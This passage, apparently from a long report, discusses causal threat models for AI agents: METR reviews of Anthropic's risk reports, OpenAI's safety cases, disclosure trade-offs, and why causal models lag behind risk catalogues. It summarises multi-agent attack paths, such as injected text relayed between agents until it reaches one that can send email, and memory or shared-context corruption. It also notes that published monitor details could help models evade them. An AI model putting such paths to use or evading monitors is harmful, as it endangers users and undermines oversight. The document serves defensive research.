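METR had reached similar verdicts before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), the company put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". The following March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from a later model was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In a May review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automating AI research but did not accept that its evidence was adequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November,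 METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's agreement offers some reassurance about the overall risk, but it doesn't support each step of Anthropic's reasoning.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Companies in aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment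 incidents.

OpenAI had gone further by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review is valuable because many of Anthropic's pathways could begin inside the developer, before any customer has access.

A safety case starts from the conclusion that the risk is acceptable and sets out the claims that support it, whereas a causal threat model starts from a hazard or a harm. A developer that writes only the safety case may choose claims it can defend and overlook a pathway they don't cover. The threat model should therefore come first, so that reviewers can check whether the safety case covers every pathway in it.

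### How much developers should publish

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. An attacker could use a complete threat model to find the weakest route. A detailed account of how monitors work could also enter the training data of a later model, which might then be better at avoiding them.

Commercial secrecy has had a larger visible effect so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers advance faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase risk. By contrast, METR's earlier report on four companies' internal agents states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its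 conclusions. The conflict between safety and secrecy therefore seems sharpest when the evidence concerns how quickly a company can improve its models.

The security argument for withholding threat models is strong for biological weapons and for unfixed gaps in a monitor. It is much weaker for accidents, since they involve no attacker who could use the details. A fraudster gains little from learning that an agent might misread an unclear hotel note, but every company that runs a booking agent could use the information. Many attack chains are also already public, including the spread of injected text between OpenClaw agents.

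Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists could judge the investigators' work. Cotra works with METR and so has an interest in a larger role for outside investigators, but she also applies the standard to METR. In its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, METR described its methods but didn't share its prompts or code, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

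Tiered disclosure is a compromise that gives different readers different amounts of information. Under the Code, the AI Office already receives the results of a developer's risk modelling, redacted only where national security law requires it, while the public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a level in between. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that include a disclosure period before publication.

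Delay works well for security gaps, because the reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the developer has fixed the gap. The Code normally limits such delays to 30 business days when independent evaluators want to publish their findings. Delay is less useful for commercial secrets, which can stay valuable for years. Tiers also leave out the companies that connect agents to their own systems, since they are neither regulators nor assessors. A sensible division would look like this:

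| Part of the threat model | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Steps, conditions and general safeguards | Everyone, except where the steps would help someone build a weapon |
| Tests and results behind each link | Everyone where possible, otherwise assessors and regulators |
| Gaps in current safeguards | Assessors and regulators at once, everyone after a fix |
| Training methods and research productivity | Assessors and regulators |

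A developer can disclose that evidence exists even when the evidence itself has to stay secret. In its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A published threat model could mark each arrow in the same way, so that a company building on the developer's model would know which ones it can check and which it has to take on trust.

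## Why causal models lag behind catalogues

Developers can disclose only the threat models that somebody has built. Reuel and colleagues described a shortage of these models. As of late 2026, the shortage has eased a lot for some kinds of failure chain but persists for others, so an explanation of the lag also has to account for this difference.

### Where the lag has narrowed

The catalogues have kept growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository started with 777 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

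Causal work has grown too, mainly on attacks. For a single agent, analysts can draw on MATRA's attack trees and on tests that followed a false memory in OpenClaw through to a refund. For several agents, *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works and identifies eight recurring attack paths, each running from the attacker's starting position, through exchanges between agents, to a harm. In one path, trusted agents relay a stranger's text until it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists 14 ways to attack multi-agent systems with injected text and measures how often each succeeds against six agents working together. Four defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

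The evidence for the eight paths is uneven. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on attacks that exhaust shared resources, or on agents that gradually steer one another away from their goals. They also describe a longer chain, in which an instruction spreads, changes a group's decision, gains another agent's authority and finally exposes private data. They assembled this chain from separate papers and don't claim any one study demonstrates all of it.

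There is less work on accidents among several agents. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations and named only two without an explicit attacker, both about privacy, though a review of security research would naturally find few. Exceptions elsewhere include Vaid's experiments on copied cheating and Wang and Saxena's simulated market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve, models a population of agents built on the same AI model. In their mathematics, the shared AI model creates a minimum level of risk that adding agents can't remove. They also derive a threshold for cascades in which each event makes further events more likely. A bank would still have to estimate how strongly its own agents react to one another.

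| Chain | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, attacker | Attack trees, and experiments on the whole chain | Ratings that stay valid when the software changes |
| One agent, no attacker | Adapted attack trees, and STPA for a calendar agent | Data on how often agents make each mistake |
| Several agents, attacker | Eight recurring paths, and measured spread between OpenClaw agents | Evidence on shared resources, gradual steering and recovery |
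| Several agents, no attacker | Experiments on copied cheating, simulated markets and mathematical models | Chains traced in companies' working systems |

### Routes multiply faster than agents

One possible explanation is that interaction creates too many chains to write down. Suppose that every agent in a company can message every other, and an analyst wants to list the ways a false account number could get from the mail agent to the payment agent without visiting any agent twice. The account number can pass through any selection of the other agents, in any order. With *m* other agents, the number of routes is:

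1 + *m* + *m*(*m* − 1) + … + *m*!

With four agents, there are two possible intermediaries between any given pair (*m* = 2) and five routes from one to the other: one direct, two through one intermediary and two through both. With ten agents there are 109,601 routes, and with eleven there are 986,410. The catalogue entry "insecure messages between agents" does not get longer as agents are added.

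But an analyst doesn't need to list the routes, because they share agents and links, and a map shows each agent and link only once. Ten agents have 10 × 9 = 90 one-way links between them, and eleven have 110. If only the payment agent can release money, all 109,601 routes end at the same tool call, so one reliable check of the account number there covers them all. Many systems also have far fewer routes. If every message has to go through an orchestrator, exactly one route connects any two of the other agents. Yang and colleagues describe MESA, a method that finds the links that matter most for security, so that defenders can concentrate on those.

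This reply works as long as the next step doesn't depend on how a message arrived, but sometimes it does. For example, rewording made injected text less persuasive as it passed between OpenClaw agents. An analyst can handle this by drawing each agent once for every form the message might take. With three forms, ten agents become 30 points on the map, which is still manageable.

A route missing from the map, like the default network in mini-SWE-agent, is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step doesn't protect a system if another route to the same harm stays open.

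Accidents can also get past a check that would stop an attack. When thousands of agents overload a database, each request may be legitimate, and a program that examines requests one at a time would approve them all. The check at the choke point has to measure their combined effect, as the pause in E-mini trading did. The growing number of routes therefore explains why nobody writes out multi-agent chains one by one, but it is a weak reason not to draw a map.

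### Lists are cheaper to extend

An author can add an entry to a catalogue without reconsidering the others, but a new arrow in a causal map can change what the rest of the map implies. Paulsen added six arrows to the Norwegian telecoms map, which created seven loops and led to a new set of priorities for planners.

Lists of risks are convenient, but they can hide differences in how people think each risk would cause harm. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the severity of 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that experts may have imagined different causal pathways for the same risk. Two experts who both answer 15% may therefore be thinking of unrelated events, in which case their agreement wouldn't help anyone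 decide which step in a pathway to block.

Lists are longer than causal models in every field, partly because adding an entry to a list takes little work. Causal models of accidents among several agents lag furthest behind, which the ease of listing doesn't explain. Part of the reason is that an analyst can start from an attacker's goal, while an accident may begin with nothing that looks wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises the premise of STPA that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts that each work as designed. Testing each part separately won't reveal what to include in a model of such an accident.

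### Evaluations that don't isolate the links

Most evaluations of multi-agent systems do run several agents together, but few show what the interaction contributed. Yang and colleagues looked for two kinds of comparison:

- **One agent against several.** If an attack would also work on a single agent, researchers can compare the two cases. Of 21 evaluations where this applied, six did so.
- **The same system with one relationship changed.** If the failure needs several agents, researchers can remove a link or change who reports to whom. Of 36 evaluations where this applied, 12 made a comparison of this kind.

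Twenty of the 44 evaluations recorded everything the agents did, but only one of these turned the record into a graph of which events depended on which. Even such a graph doesn't prove causation, so Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with one step changed.

Comparisons like these can change a study's conclusion. Without one, Vaid might have blamed teamwork for cheating that came mostly from one sentence in his instructions.

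Some newer evaluations measure links. *HARP* (2026) compares the harm at the agents or channels under attack with the harm across the whole system. Compromising one specialist agent gave the clearest signs of amplification, corrupting shared context succeeded most often, and corrupting memory did the most damage. A company that ranks threats by success rate alone could therefore protect shared context first, even though corrupting memory did more damage.

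This explanation fits the uneven progress well. A researcher who plants an attack already knows the first step and can trace what follows, while someone investigating an accident needs good records to find the first step.

### Incident records that omit steps

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting forms, which differ in how much information they collect about causes. Under the European Commission's template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and a later report covers the root cause. The OECD's framework records from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether several systems interacted. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries.

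Public databases contain less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that they rely on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. It recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools involved, so that investigators can ask for them.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing material matters, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts marked which component was responsible for each failure and the step at which the failure became inevitable. An AI investigator with the full record identified the component 66% of the time and the step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it identified the step only 17% of the time. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy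 on the step from 30% to 33%.

Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in an older benchmark that records only what agents produced. They judged that in at least 21% of these, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has since got the best results on this benchmark. The method works backwards from the final failure to the information it depended on, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It found the decisive step in 33% of the cases in one part of the benchmark and 50% in the other. Without the search for loops, the 50% fell to 33%. Neither study tested the strongest AI models of late 2026, which may do better.

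The two studies define the decisive step differently, so better investigators won't settle every case. Suppose a booking agent misreads a hotel's note and a checking agent approves the payment. Liao and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task, which here is the misreading. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the failure was still avoidable until that agent missed the error. A causal threat model should include both steps, since a company could put a safeguard at either.

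### Few outcomes, several owners and constant change

Models of catastrophe are hard to test because there are few outcomes to check them against. Jackson and colleagues point out that an insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices complete one stage of an attack.

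This is a much weaker excuse for not modelling everyday failures, which are plentiful. The 220 failures that Chen and colleagues studied came from only 380 runs. They were failed tasks, and most failed tasks hurt nobody, but a company could use them to learn to trace causal chains before a more harmful failure occurs.

Divided ownership is a better explanation for chains that cross company boundaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. Failures can arise between organisations, and no single organisation can control them. Commercial secrecy makes it even harder to reconstruct what happened. Even inside one company, automatic monitoring misses many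 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

But ownership doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Anthropic controls the agents it uses internally, yet its eight pathways don't include ways those agents could fail together.

Rapid change also explains only part of the lag, because it makes causal models hard to maintain but doesn't prevent people from building them. Causal models go out of date, as MATRA's trees may have done, but categories do too. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Single agents such as OpenClaw change as fast as anything in the field, yet they have some of the most detailed causal models.

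Missing evidence about links fits the pattern best of these explanations. The problem is greatest for accidents among several agents, and it is worse when the agents belong to different companies.

### What experts have asked for

Lack of interest probably doesn't explain the lag. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to score 105 areas of technical AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5, both for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Ranked by the product of the two average scores, research on measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems came 7th, multi-agent security 8th, and safety in multi-agent interactions 11th.

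Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part in the survey, between December 2024 and March 2025, and only six or seven rated each of these three areas. If one of the seven who rated multi-agent evaluation had given it a 3 for importance instead of a 5, that area would have dropped from 7th to 14th. The ranking also leaves out 29 areas because too few people rated them. The survey is reasonable evidence that some specialists wanted this work, but it doesn't establish the order of priorities, and it had no question about causal threat models as such.

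In the larger study, Saeri and colleagues asked how severe the risks were instead of how promising the research was. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe, which included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. The two results are compatible, since research on a less severe risk can still be a good use of money.

Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, deals with causal models directly. It draws on a workshop of 22 experts and groups the open questions under five headings:

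| Area | Examples of open questions |
|---|---|
| Structure | Which kind of diagram suits which risk? Can different teams reuse the same parts? |
| Scope and detail | How many scenarios are enough? How finely should a model divide each one? |
| Evidence | How should analysts combine tests, incident data and expert judgement? Can AI models stand in for experts? |
| Checking and updating | What makes a model good enough if nobody can compare it with outcomes? When should analysts revise it? |
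| Institutions | Who should build the models, who should check them, and who should see the details? |

Participants largely agreed that the field will need several models of the same risk. If one safeguard works better than another in models built on different assumptions, a decision-maker can use that result even if the models' damage estimates are far apart.

The paper covers catastrophic misuse (mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and part of the risk of losing control of AI. It mentions cascading failures among agents but doesn't treat them separately. Its agenda is therefore a good guide to modelling a criminal who uses AI, but less complete for modelling a company whose own agents overload its reviewers.

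### Detailed models now, or evidence first

Some of the workshop's participants doubted that current data justify more detailed models. When evidence is sparse or biased, extra detail can make a model look more accurate while making its results depend heavily on guesses. Detailed models also need constant updating, and participants worried that the few people in the field would struggle to keep up with new risks.

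Some arithmetic supports their doubt. Suppose an expert can estimate the probability of a whole chain to within a factor of ten. An analyst divides the chain into ten steps, estimates each and multiplies the results. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the analyst matches the expert only by estimating each step to within a factor of:

10^(1/√10) ≈ 2.1

If all the errors are in the same direction, each estimate has to be within a factor of 10^(1/10), or about 26%. Dividing a chain into steps improves the estimate only if the steps are much easier to estimate than the whole. That is plausible for a refund agent with a year of logs, but much less so for an AI system that escapes human control.

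The case for building detailed models now is that they are useful before anyone adds numbers. According to Jackson and colleagues, building a model reveals hidden assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks. MATRA's tree exposed the gaps in OpenClaw's sandbox without precise probabilities. Researchers who gather evidence first also risk gathering the wrong evidence. Many of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited fully recorded what agents did but didn't isolate the effect of any causal link. With a causal model, the researchers would have known which link to remove to test its effect.

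The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the doubts are mostly about precise numerical estimates, and many of the benefits come from describing the steps in detail. An analyst can write down every step, condition and safeguard in a chain and still describe its likelihood only as "rare" or "common".

A detailed model is worth building now when one organisation controls the agents, keeps logs and has to decide where to put a safeguard against a high-stakes action, such as a payment or a deletion. To choose between two safeguards, the organisation only needs to know which works better, and a week of records may be enough to correct the worst guesses in the model.

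A coarse model is the better choice when the causal chain crosses companies that don't share records, when the software will change within months, or when the only decision is which of many risks to investigate next. The money saved can pay for testing the most doubtful links.

Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release is harder than either of these tasks. It requires an upper limit on the risk, and Jackson and colleagues warn that models built from selected scenarios tend to give a lower limit, because they leave out all the other scenarios. Adding detail to the selected scenarios doesn't fix this. For example, a travel company could model every tool call involved in payment fraud and still leave out the risk of a hotel agent going offline halfway through a booking.
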